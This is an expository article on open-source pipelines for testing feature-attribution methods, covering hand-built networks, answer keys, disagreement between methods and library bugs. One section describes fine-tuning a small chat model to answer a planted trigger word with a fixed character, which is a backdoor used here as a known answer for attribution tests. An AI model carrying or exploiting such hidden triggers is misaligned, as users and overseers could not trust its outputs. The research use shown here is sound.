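# Open-source pipelines for testing explanation methods: where attribution tools fail and what the tests can show

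## Attribution methods and the parts of a testing pipeline

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a row of a table or a sentence, into an output, such as a credit score or a label for the sentence's mood. Most modern models use so many numerical weights that nobody can tell from reading them why an input led to a particular output. Attribution methods give a partial explanation by assigning each feature of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A feature can be a column, a pixel, or a token, which is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit. Explanation libraries, which are free software packages such as Captum and SHAP, compute these scores for almost any model.

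The scores can be misleading because a method may rely on an assumption that doesn't hold for a particular model, or a library may contain a bug. Researchers have therefore written testing pipelines, which are reusable code that runs models, attribution methods and metrics over a set of test cases and reports where the explanations fall short.

### What an attribution is

Suppose a model scores loan applicants by the rule score = 2 × income − debt, with both amounts in tens of thousands. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 gets a score of 4. Compared with an applicant with no income or debt, income contributes +6 and debt −2, for a total of 4.

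These numbers depend on using zeros as the baseline, the reference input that stands for a feature being absent. A different baseline gives a different attribution. If the baseline is an average applicant with an income of 3, a debt of 1 and a score of 5, the same person's income contributes nothing and their debt contributes −1. Common baselines are a black or blurred picture for images and a blank token for text.

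For text, attribution methods score tokens instead of columns. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) give an example in *ferret*, which describes a library of the same name that computes and scores attributions for text classifiers. They ran a sentiment classifier on "Great movie for a great nap!", which a reader would take as a joke at the film's expense. The printed output gives Positive a probability of 0.92, although the paper's text inconsistently reports the prediction as Negative. One attribution method, SHAP, gave "Great" and "great" +0.35 each towards Positive and "nap" about zero. If those scores are right, the prediction came from the word "great", and "nap", which makes the sentence a joke, had little effect.

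### Seven methods

In the formulas below, f is the model's output, x the input, xᵢ its i-th feature and x′ the baseline. The definitions follow a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

The *gradient* is the slope of the output with respect to one feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ. It measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. In the loan model, it is 2 for income and −1 for debt for every applicant.

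*Gradient × input* multiplies that slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which gives the +6 and −2 of the loan example. The scores add up to the output only when the model is linear. Both this method and the plain gradient also go wrong where the model's response has flattened out. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output is 0.993 higher than at x = 0 but the slope is only 0.034, so both methods make the feature look nearly irrelevant.

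*Integrated Gradients* repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplying by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software replaces the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and the method recovers the full 0.993 on the flattened curve.

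*DeepLIFT* also aims to divide f(x) − f(x′) among the features, but without computing an integral. It runs the network on the input and the baseline, calculates the difference in each neuron's activation, and passes these differences backwards through the layers to give each feature its share. Its scores are close to those of Integrated Gradients in simple networks, but not in networks with attention layers, which current language models use.

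*Feature ablation*, which Sarpong and Commey list as occlusion, replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ). It needs no access to the model's internals.

*LIME* creates many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. They depend on how the user samples the copies and measures their distance from the original.

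*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change it makes to the output when features join one at a time, taken over all possible orders of joining:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, which is generally too many to compute beyond about 20 features. SHAP is a family of approximations and the library that popularised them. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that fitting on all 2^d feature sets would return the Shapley values.

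All the methods that measure contributions agree on the loan model. Their results differ when features interact, though each is correct by its method's definition. Sarpong and Commey use the two-column model f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (½, ½). Feature ablation gives (1, 1), because removing either column reduces the product to 0, and gradient × input also gives (1, 1). With a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), because only the second column differs from the baseline.

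Correlated columns complicate attribution further. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, ablation and the common form of Shapley values query the model at points such as (1, 0), which no real case resembles and where nothing in training constrained the output. Some versions of Shapley values avoid such points by averaging only over cases that could occur given the features already present. But these versions measure a different quantity, and can credit a column that the model ignores because it carries information about a column that the model uses.

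### Why nobody can look up the right answer

The usual standard for testing an explanation is faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks. An explanation of the nap sentence that singled out "nap" would look sensible to a reader, but it would be unfaithful if the classifier never used the word.

Faithfulness is easy to define but hard to check. Nobody knows exactly how a trained model uses each feature, so there is no known correct attribution to compare against. In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) add that there is no accepted definition of a correct explanation, and that people are poor judges of one, partly because they tend to forget that the explanation should describe the model and not the task.

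Relying on a consensus among several methods does not work well either, because they often disagree. Attanasio and colleagues compared six variants on the nap sentence. For the word "nap", the scores towards Positive were 0.23 (gradient), 0.17 (LIME), 0.11 (gradient × input), 0.03 and −0.24 (two versions of Integrated Gradients) and roughly zero (SHAP). For the opening "Great", only SHAP and the plain gradient gave a positive score. A developer looking for the cause of the misreading would get a different explanation from each variant.

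Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about how often explanation methods disagree. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement. They minded when methods differed on the top features, their order or their signs, but hardly any minded differences in the raw numbers. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

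The team then ran six methods on tabular, text and image data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On news sentences, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

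Some of this disagreement is expected. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, as one would predict when one pair measures slopes and the other measures contributions. Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share their baseline and other assumptions. This is mathematically sound, but it is less help to the person with the loan denial, who has two charts with opposite signs and wants to know whether the bankruptcy counted against the applicant. In a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed practitioners either settling such conflicts by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them.

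### The pipeline, stage by stage

A testing pipeline is meant to help people choose an attribution method based on evidence rather than preference. Every pipeline has the same stages: test data, a model, an attribution method, a metric, a comparison and a verdict. A fault in any one stage is enough to produce a bad result.

The test data may lack the information a test needs. When two columns are correlated, a model can rely on either, and it is impossible to tell from the data alone which attribution is right. Text datasets often come with human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Rationales record what persuaded the annotators, so a faithful account of a badly trained model will score poorly against them. The sample may also be too small. Attanasio and colleagues compared methods on hate speech with ten posts, which was enough to demonstrate the software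 but too few to rank the methods.

A model may not work the way the tester assumes. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena et al., 2022) describes a synthetic dataset whose labels depend on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model trained on these data may use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An attribution method that correctly reports C and D then fails the test, because the tester compared its output with the rule that produced the labels and not with the model.

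The attribution stage depends on getting the method's definition, its settings and the code right. Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022), in *Compare-xAI*, run every algorithm with its default parameters, reasoning that most users do the same. About half of the algorithms have at least one parameter to set, and some would do better with tuning, so a failure in the benchmark may be due to a default setting. Errors can also come from the code. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found an implementation discrepancy in a popular library while testing methods.

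Where no known answer exists, a pipeline usually uses a perturbation metric, which removes or changes features and measures the effect on the model's output. Removed features have to be replaced with some value, so the metric depends on a baseline, just as the method does. Hedström and colleagues show that changing only the value that replaces removed pixels can change which method ranks best. A metric can also favour a method by construction. One of ferret's metrics correlates an explanation with the drops in output from deleting one token at a time. Feature ablation uses those same drops as its explanation, so it would get a perfect score whatever its merits. On the nap sentence, one version of Integrated Gradients ranked best of the six on this metric and worst on another.

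A metric value means little without a point of comparison, such as a known answer, a rival method or the same method on a different group of inputs. OpenXAI also includes a dummy method that assigns random scores, which is a useful baseline but an easy one to beat. The number of runs also matters, because LIME and the sampled forms of SHAP give somewhat different scores each time. Belaid and colleagues run each experiment once, without fixing the random seed, to imitate ordinary use, so an unlucky draw counts against a method as much as a real defect does.

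The verdict turns the results into a pass, a fail or a place in a ranking. In Compare-xAI, each test yields a score between 0 and 1, the tests fall into five categories, and the top level is a single number for "comprehensibility". A single number helps someone choose a tool quickly, but it can hide a complete failure on one test behind successes on twenty others, and the failed test may be the one that matters for the user's model.

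Because the stages run in a chain, the final score does not show which stage failed. Suppose a pipeline runs Integrated Gradients on the product model x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), expects (½, ½) and gets (0, 1). The error score would be the same for four possible causes. Someone may have left the baseline at (1, 0), for which (0, 1) is the correct answer. The model may have learned to use x₂ alone because x₁ never varied in the training data, in which case (0, 1) describes it accurately. A bug may have dropped a column. Or the tester may have intended to use the (1, 0) baseline and written down the wrong expected result.

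Lee and colleagues use the term "blame problem" for the difficulty of telling whether the method or the model is at fault, and argue that hand-built models with known workings remove it. Such models do rule out the model as the cause, but the failure could still come from the library, the settings or the tester's expectation, as the discrepancy that the same team found in a library shows. Belaid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed test in their own benchmark counts against the whole algorithm without locating the error. Testers can narrow down the cause by changing one part while holding the rest fixed, for example by replacing the trained model with a hand-built one, using a second library's version of the same method, or choosing another baseline. If the failure goes away after one swap, the replaced part is the likely cause.

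### The open toolkits

Six open toolkits cover most of this ground. They differ mainly in which stages they supply and in whether they come with known answers.

| Toolkit | What it supplies | Known answers | Can users add methods? | Maintained in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus (2022) | 27 metrics at launch; no datasets | No | Yes: it scores attributions computed elsewhere | Installable; latest release July 2025 |
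| OpenXAI (2022) | Six methods and a random one, 22 metrics, five real tabular datasets, a synthetic data generator, trained models, leaderboards | For the synthetic data (disputed) | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| ferret (2022) | Four methods, six metrics, text datasets | No; human rationales only | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| M4 (2023) | Real and synthetic datasets | Partly | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Compare-xAI (2022) | More than 22 tests, with results for more than 16 algorithms | Expected patterns, not exact values | Yes | Unconfirmed |
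| XAI-Units (2025) | Synthetic tabular, image and text data, hand-built and trained models, metrics | Yes, for most tests | Yes | Unconfirmed |

The M4 row is based on Lee and colleagues' comparison of toolkits. In the Compare-xAI row, an expected pattern is a statement such as "these two features must get equal scores" or "feature A must rank highest". Belaid and colleagues prefer patterns to exact targets because methods with different definitions can all satisfy the same pattern. However, a method can satisfy a pattern even when its scores are too large or too small.

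Quantus is still in use but shows little sign of active development. In June 2026, the *quantus* page on the download counter pepy.tech still listed version 0.6.0, dated 21 July 2025, as the latest and showed 1,385 downloads over the previous 30 days. The repository listing *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* dates the last code change to the same day and lists 58 open issues. Before building on one of the other five, it is worth checking the date of its last commit and running its examples.

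Of OpenXAI's 22 metrics, eight measure faithfulness, three measure stability under small changes to the input, and eleven measure fairness by comparing those scores between groups. Each fairness metric is the majority group's average score minus the minority group's. Software for detecting a group gap, a difference in explanation quality between groups of inputs, was therefore freely available in 2022, and later pipelines that compare sentences about women with sentences about men extend this idea.

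The other reason is that OpenXAI has known answers. Agarwal and colleagues designed its generator to avoid the trap of features A to D. It draws well-separated clusters of points with independent features and fixes which features influence the label in each cluster. They offer a proof that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the same rule. The software includes both the answers and metrics for checking explanations against them, so Lee and colleagues are too harsh when their comparison lists OpenXAI as having no ground truth. But their objection has force, because the proof covers only accurate models and ordinary training produces imperfect ones. For the tabular tests in XAI-Units, they avoided this problem by building the networks by hand, so that training could not pull the model away from the intended rule.

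## Tests on models whose workings are known

A known-answer test needs a model for which someone can state the right attribution in advance. For several years, researchers invented data and trained an ordinary network on it, assuming the network would learn the rule behind the labels. That assumption proved unreliable, and XAI-Units and a few related projects now set a network's weights by hand so that what it computes is known. Knowing this still doesn't determine how much credit each feature deserves for the result, and the answer keys (the lists of expected attributions) differ on this, sometimes within one benchmark.

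### Why known data are not enough

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, an early library of this kind. Its synthetic data follow distributions simple enough that the true Shapley values can be computed efficiently, which is rarely possible with real data. In 2022, CLEVR-XAI supplied computer-generated pictures with known answers. One of CLEVR-XAI's makers welcomed the finding that layer-wise relevance propagation, a method he had helped to develop, was among the best performers, according to *benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. This doesn't prove bias, but whoever decides what counts as the right answer may also have developed one of the methods being tested.

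Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, made the task harder. They set one linear and three non-linear classification problems, using generated pictures of tetrominoes (Tetris pieces) on background noise. Because they placed the shapes themselves, they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They trained networks of three architectures and found that popular attribution methods often did no better than random scores or an edge detector, which does not use the model at all. The explanations also differed greatly between architectures, which makes the poor scores harder to interpret. If three networks solve the same task in different ways, faithful explanations of them ought to differ, and a single answer key based on the data cannot be right for all three.

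Researchers still work this way. *EXACT* (2024) describes a platform that packages such datasets with trained models and metrics, and builds on earlier studies of up to 16 methods. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports experiments on 40,000 tetromino pictures and on brain scans with artificial lesions. The researchers tuned every method's settings on separate validation data before scoring it, so poor default settings are less likely to explain a bad result. In both papers, how the trained network works remains an open question.

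Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AttributionLab* that the assumption about training can be wrong. They designed pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects near the edge. A faithful explanation would therefore fail the test, as with the correlated features described in *OpenXAI*. The underlying problem is that many equally accurate models can rely on different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

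Known data are almost enough in one situation, when they cover every possible combination of features. The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* have twelve true-or-false features, include each of the 4,096 combinations exactly once, and list the relevant features for every row. A network that labels every row correctly therefore agrees with the rule on all true-or-false inputs. Its behaviour at in-between values such as 0.5 is still undetermined, and Integrated Gradients evaluates the network at such values. The listed features are therefore a reliable reference only for methods that keep to true-or-false inputs.

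### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by programming an image network themselves. Its task is to find the most common colour among the patches in a picture. The building block is the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole number x, the expression

Sᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. It follows that ReLU(S_{N−1}(x) − S_N(x)) equals 1 only when x is exactly N. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour: the network adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small conventional image network, and every pixel in a coloured patch counts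 equally by design.

The team scored each method by how well its attributions overlapped with the relevant pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a pass mark of 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline (0, 0, 0) and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20). This is partly because the formula gives a background pixel exactly zero when it equals its baseline. Occlusion depended on the baseline in the same way. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their influence wrong, so it passed only when the team ignored signs. For every method except DeepSHAP, changing the settings turned a fail into a pass, so the method's basic design did not cause the failure.

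Developers of attribution methods usually claim that their methods work for a whole class of models. Zhang and colleagues note that a test on one model in the class can refute this claim if the method does badly, but a pass can't confirm it because the other models remain untested.

Lee and colleagues applied the idea to tabular data in XAI-Units and broke it into small pieces, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. Each hand-built network has one behaviour:

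- A weighted sum multiplies each feature by a fixed weight.
- In the conflict network, every ordinary feature has a partner that can cancel its effect.
- In the interaction network, a switch with the value 0 or 1 selects which of two weights applies to a feature.
- Pertinent negatives are features whose absence changes the output.
- In the network for shattered gradients, the slope changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs.
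- Boolean networks compute AND, OR and longer logical rules.

Most datasets have ten features, and the conflict data also have ten cancelling partners. The team scored each method on 1,000 test rows and repeated the experiment five times. For comparison, they also trained a conventional network with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data. The table gives the mean squared difference between the attributions and the answer key, so lower is better. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

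| Method | Conflicts, hand-built | Conflicts, trained | Interactions, hand-built | Pertinent negatives, hand-built | OR, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
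| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

All methods did well on the weighted sum, with errors of at most 0.005 on the hand-built version. Gradient × input had the worst failures in the table, because a slope measured at one point does not reflect a jump elsewhere. KernelSHAP did far worse on conflicts than Shapley sampling although both estimate the same quantity, which suggests a problem with the estimator or its settings. A test on another network revealed the discrepancy in Captum's version of DeepLIFT.

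Two of the tests show less than their names suggest. The test for shattered gradients has no known correct explanation to compare against. Its default score measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a faithful explanation should change abruptly if the model does. For pertinent negatives, Lee and colleagues write that the methods struggled, but five of the seven variants they ran had an error of 0.000 on the hand-built network. The problems were mostly with the trained networks, whose own predictions had a mean squared error of 1.100, larger than any of the attribution errors on them.

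### One network and four answer keys

The three gradient-based methods all have an error of exactly 0.175 on conflicts. A two-input network, f = ReLU(x − 2c) with x = c = 1 and a baseline of zero, illustrates why. Its output is 1 when only x is present, and 0 when only c, both inputs or neither are present. So x would raise the output if c did not block it.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). x − 2c is negative at every point along the way, so the output and the slopes are zero, and the method returns attributions of (0, 0).

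Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two orders in which x and c can be added. If x is added first, it raises the output by 1, and c then lowers it by 1. If c is added first, neither feature changes the output. The Shapley values are therefore ½ for x and −½ for c.

Under feature ablation, the output stays at 0 without x and rises to 1 without c, so the attribution is (0, −1).

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical version of the same unit. Chest pain raises the estimated risk of a heart attack, and pain that worsens with breathing cancels the increase. Gradient-based methods score both symptoms at zero, as if the model had used neither.

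According to the appendix of XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues derived the conflict key by sequential ablation. They removed c and recorded the change, then removed x as well and recorded the further change. In the small network, this gives 1 for x and −1 for c, which matches none of the three methods. Other keys are just as easy to define, and each ranks the methods differently. The entries below are mean squared errors.

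| Answer key for (x, c) | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove c, then x (XAI-Units): (1, −1) | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| Remove x, then c: (0, 0) | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| Average of the two orders: (½, −½) | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| Remove each one alone: (0, −1) | ½ | ¼ | 0 |

Each method matches at least one answer key perfectly. The model is fully known in all four rows and all three calculations are exact, so the differences come from the definition of a feature's contribution.

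In the small network, even an exact Shapley calculation has an error of ¼ under the XAI-Units key, a quarter of the error of Integrated Gradients. The ratio in the published benchmark is similar, at 0.055 to 0.175, or a little under a third. Much of the 0.055 therefore probably comes from the difference between the Shapley definition of a correct attribution and the key's, and more samples would not remove that part.

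The XAI-Units key, (1, −1), is still a reasonable choice for this test because it tells someone who wants to know why the output is 0 that x pushed it up and c held it down. Dejl and colleagues formalize this requirement. They call a conflict hidden if the blocked feature gets a score of zero, and underreported if its score is smaller than the effect it would have had without opposition. By that standard, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation both hide the conflict in the small network, and Shapley values underreport it. The two projects share authors, and Dejl and colleagues also propose a new attribution method for revealing such conflicts, so the key is based on a considered view of what an explanation is for. Users with a different purpose could reject it. For example, (0, −1) is more useful to someone who wants to know which single change would alter the decision.

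For interactions, Lee and colleagues reverse the order they use for conflicts and remove the ordinary feature before the switch. Suppose the weight on x is 1 when the switch c is 0, and 3 when c is 1. At x = c = 1 the output is 3. Removing x first brings the output to 0, and removing c then changes nothing, so the answer key gives x the full 3 and c nothing. Shapley values give 2 to x and 1 to c, because the switch raises the output from 1 to 3 when x is present. Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 in the interaction column is thus at least partly due to its crediting the switch. If the switch had been removed first, the key would have given 1 to x and 2 to c.

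Integrated Gradients' perfect score on interactions also depends on how the team implemented the switch. If the network computed x · (1 + 2c), which gives identical outputs whenever c is 0 or 1, the method would return (2, 1) as well. Building a network by hand removes the uncertainty about training, but the builder makes choices that the data don't determine.

An answer key made by ablation favours feature ablation on weighted sums and pertinent negatives, because the key uses that method's own formula, although Lee and colleagues did not run feature ablation on the tabular tests. The choice of zero as the baseline has a larger effect. A pertinent negative matters when its value is 0. Replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing, so the key assigns the feature zero importance in exactly the cases for which the test is named. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values pass because they also give zero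 to any feature that equals its baseline.

Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) reached the opposite conclusion about missing features in *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026. They built image networks by hand, as Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) had proposed in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*. One failure they list is that attribution methods do not explain when an input belongs to a class because a feature is missing. They also found that methods highlighted every instance of a concept in a picture when only some contributed to the output.

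Lee and colleagues needed another baseline for AND and OR because their Boolean features take the values −1 and 1, so zero cannot represent absence. The answer key splits the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip to reach the opposite extreme. In a ten-feature AND with three false inputs, each of the three gets a third of the credit. Ablation by single flips would give all three zero, because flipping only one of them would leave the output false.

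Definitions of a correct attribution differ most over suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship to the label but help a model cancel noise. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The best model is then x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.5, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, and their contributions relative to a baseline of zero are 1.5 and −0.5. An ablation key includes the −0.5 because the model uses x₂. Clark and colleagues count any importance assigned to a feature unrelated to the label as a false positive, so they would give x₂ zero. A method that reports (1.5, −0.5) would therefore pass a benchmark that uses the ablation key and fail one that uses their standard. The ablation key is the right one for questions about the model's computation, while their standard suits questions such as which regions of a brain scan are associated with a disease.

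### Checking patterns instead of values

Belaid and colleagues try to stay out of these disputes by checking only patterns in the scores, not their exact values. In one of their tests, a model returns 80 for a patient who has both a cough and a fever, and 0 for anyone else. To pass, a method must give the two symptoms equal scores. For a patient with both, Shapley values give 40 each and feature ablation gives 80 each, so both pass. A second model adds 10 points for a cough, so the cough must rank higher. Shapley values give 50 for the cough and 40 for the fever, ablation gives 90 and 80, and both methods pass.

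They also exclude any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct, and include only tests that earlier papers proposed. These rules make a failure harder to dismiss, but they also exclude cases like ReLU(x − 2c), where the methods differ most and users most need guidance.

This benchmark trains its models and assumes that they always learn the intended pattern. The assumption is harmless when the only features are cough and fever, since there are only four possible inputs. It is less safe in a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose edge pixels are always black. Belaid and colleagues reason that a network will learn not to rely on these pixels, so a method passes if it scores them at zero. But if black is stored as 0, ordinary training never updates the weights attached to these pixels. Unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights, they keep their random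 starting values, and the network would react if one of the pixels lit up. A plain gradient that showed this sensitivity would fail the test despite being correct.

Three of the benchmark's published totals don't match their definition. Overall "comprehensibility" is supposed to be the average of five category scores. LIME's are 89.0, 0, 99.7, 98.5 and 40.9, which average 65.6, but the table gives 82.0, the average of the four scores other than zero. Leaving out the zero also accounts for the totals of two other entries, so the software apparently treated zeros as missing data. LIME's zero came from a test with a model that discriminates by race on real records but behaves fairly on artificial ones, which hides the discrimination from methods that query altered inputs. Because LIME failed that test completely, the score was left out of its average, and LIME ranked first of the twelve entries,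 ahead of KernelSHAP at 79.3.

### A language model with a trigger word

Nobody has written the weights of a useful language model by hand, so Lee and colleagues trained a single known behaviour into an existing model. They started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and trained it further on prompts with the rare word "Bumfuzzle" inserted. The model should reply with one particular Chinese character when the word appears, and answer as before when it doesn't. The expected attribution gives the trigger word all the credit for the character.

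The team made two versions of the model. The one they trained more gently kept its general ability, scoring 50.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for the original. The other, which they call deterministic and trained more aggressively, fell to 8.0%. The attribution score is roughly the share of positive attribution that lands on the trigger word.

| Method | Deterministic version | Gentler version |
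|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Feature ablation's perfect score is due in large part to the test's design. The rule has one trigger word, and removing it switches off the reply, which is the effect ablation measures. If the team had planted two trigger words, each sufficient alone, removing either one from a prompt with both would have changed nothing, and ablation would have scored both at zero. The result supports using ablation to look for a single decisive word, but it is little evidence of how well ablation handles replies that depend on several words together.

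Integrated Gradients has a more basic difficulty with text. It moves gradually from a blank token to the real one, such as "Bumfuzzle", and the points in between don't correspond to any word. The model has never processed such inputs, so its gradients there may have nothing to do with how it handles language. Lee and colleagues think this probably explains the low score, and they cite earlier work on the same problem.

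The second column is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues describe the deterministic version as the more reliable of the two, but they report in their appendix that both versions responded to the trigger 100% of the time. That figure is for complete prompts. Attribution methods run the model on prompts with pieces blanked out, and the training did not guarantee the same response to those. The gentler model may still produce the character when part of the trigger word remains, or the blanks may disturb it in some other way. When five methods all score near zero on a trained model, the expected answer is as suspect as the methods. A direct check would be to delete the entire trigger word, measure how far the probability of the character falls, and compare this with the effect of deleting other words of similar length.

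The image tests in XAI-Units also use trained models and leave a similar doubt. On pictures of shapes against varied backgrounds, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together. For a vision transformer, which can relate any part of a picture to any other, the figure was 68% to 71%. (When the team made the background indicate the class, the figure for the convolutional network dropped to about half.) Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer's figure is lower because it can draw on the whole picture. It may use the background, in which case the explanations are accurate, or the methods may work poorly on its architecture. The hand-built vision transformers of Brandt and colleagues are better suited to distinguishing these possibilities, because their builder knows which pixels matter.

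### Do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

Nobody deploys a network with hand-set weights, so a method could fail on a construction that never arises in practice, or pass on one that is much simpler than a real network. Lee and colleagues concede that results on their networks may not carry over. They argue that synthetic models are the only way to guarantee that a model follows the expected rule, and that conflicts and interactions do occur in real applications. They also supply trained networks for comparison.

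The comparison partly supports the objection. On conflicts, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained ones, while the error of Shapley sampling rose slightly, from 0.055 to 0.068. The standard deviations across the five trials were about 0.02, so the results on the trained networks are no reason to prefer either method. Integrated Gradients improved even though the key fits the trained networks less well, given their own prediction error of 0.160. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads a conflict over many units, so a few of them still pass a signal back when others are stuck at zero. The hand-built network puts each conflict in one place, where the gradient vanishes.

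Dejl and colleagues, however, found that an average of 49% of the neurons in the trained networks they examined took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect, so the structure that makes these methods fail is common in ordinary networks. But a conflict inside one neuron need not distort an input feature's final score, since other neurons may carry the same information. The lower errors on trained networks suggest that this often happens.

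Zhang and colleagues instead made the artificial network behave more like a trained one. Trained networks often respond unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data, whereas a hand-built colour counter ignores unfamiliar colours. The team therefore added channels that switch on for any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count through random connections. They acknowledge that the result still does not fully resemble a trained network, and their tests cover only image networks without attention layers.

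The hand-built conflict test is good evidence that Integrated Gradients can miss two features that cancel each other out, but it is poor evidence of how often this will happen in a developer's own network, because the frequency depends on the network. A developer can check for the problem by taking cases where the method scores a supposedly important feature near zero, removing the other features one at a time, and seeing whether the first feature then begins to affect the output.

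## Faults in the library rather than the method

An attribution method may fail a known-answer test because its definition is unsuitable, its code has a bug, or its settings are too low for the task. The remedy could be a different method, a bug fix or a higher value for one setting.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a fault in the definition of its own method, DeepLIFT. The method's basic rule, Rescale, replaces the slope with the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). At i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, the output is 1. Rescale credits all of it to i₂, although setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Any program that follows the rule correctly will give this answer. The paper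 therefore adds another rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

### DeepLIFT and the softmax

The discrepancy that XAI-Units revealed in Captum's DeepLIFT was in the code. It appeared in the uncertainty test, which uses a hand-built classifier ending in a softmax. A softmax turns the raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some features in the test add the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a correct explanation of the classification gives them zero attribution. The error score is the mean squared attribution on these features.

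A two-class example has the logits z₁ = a + c and z₂ = c. At a = c = 1 the probability of class 1 is 0.731, compared with 0.5 at a baseline of zeros. The increase of 0.231 is entirely due to a, because c raises both logits equally.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logits instead of the probabilities, and then subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. An earlier preprint from the same group, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), makes an equivalent correction to the weights:

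w̄ᵢ = wᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ

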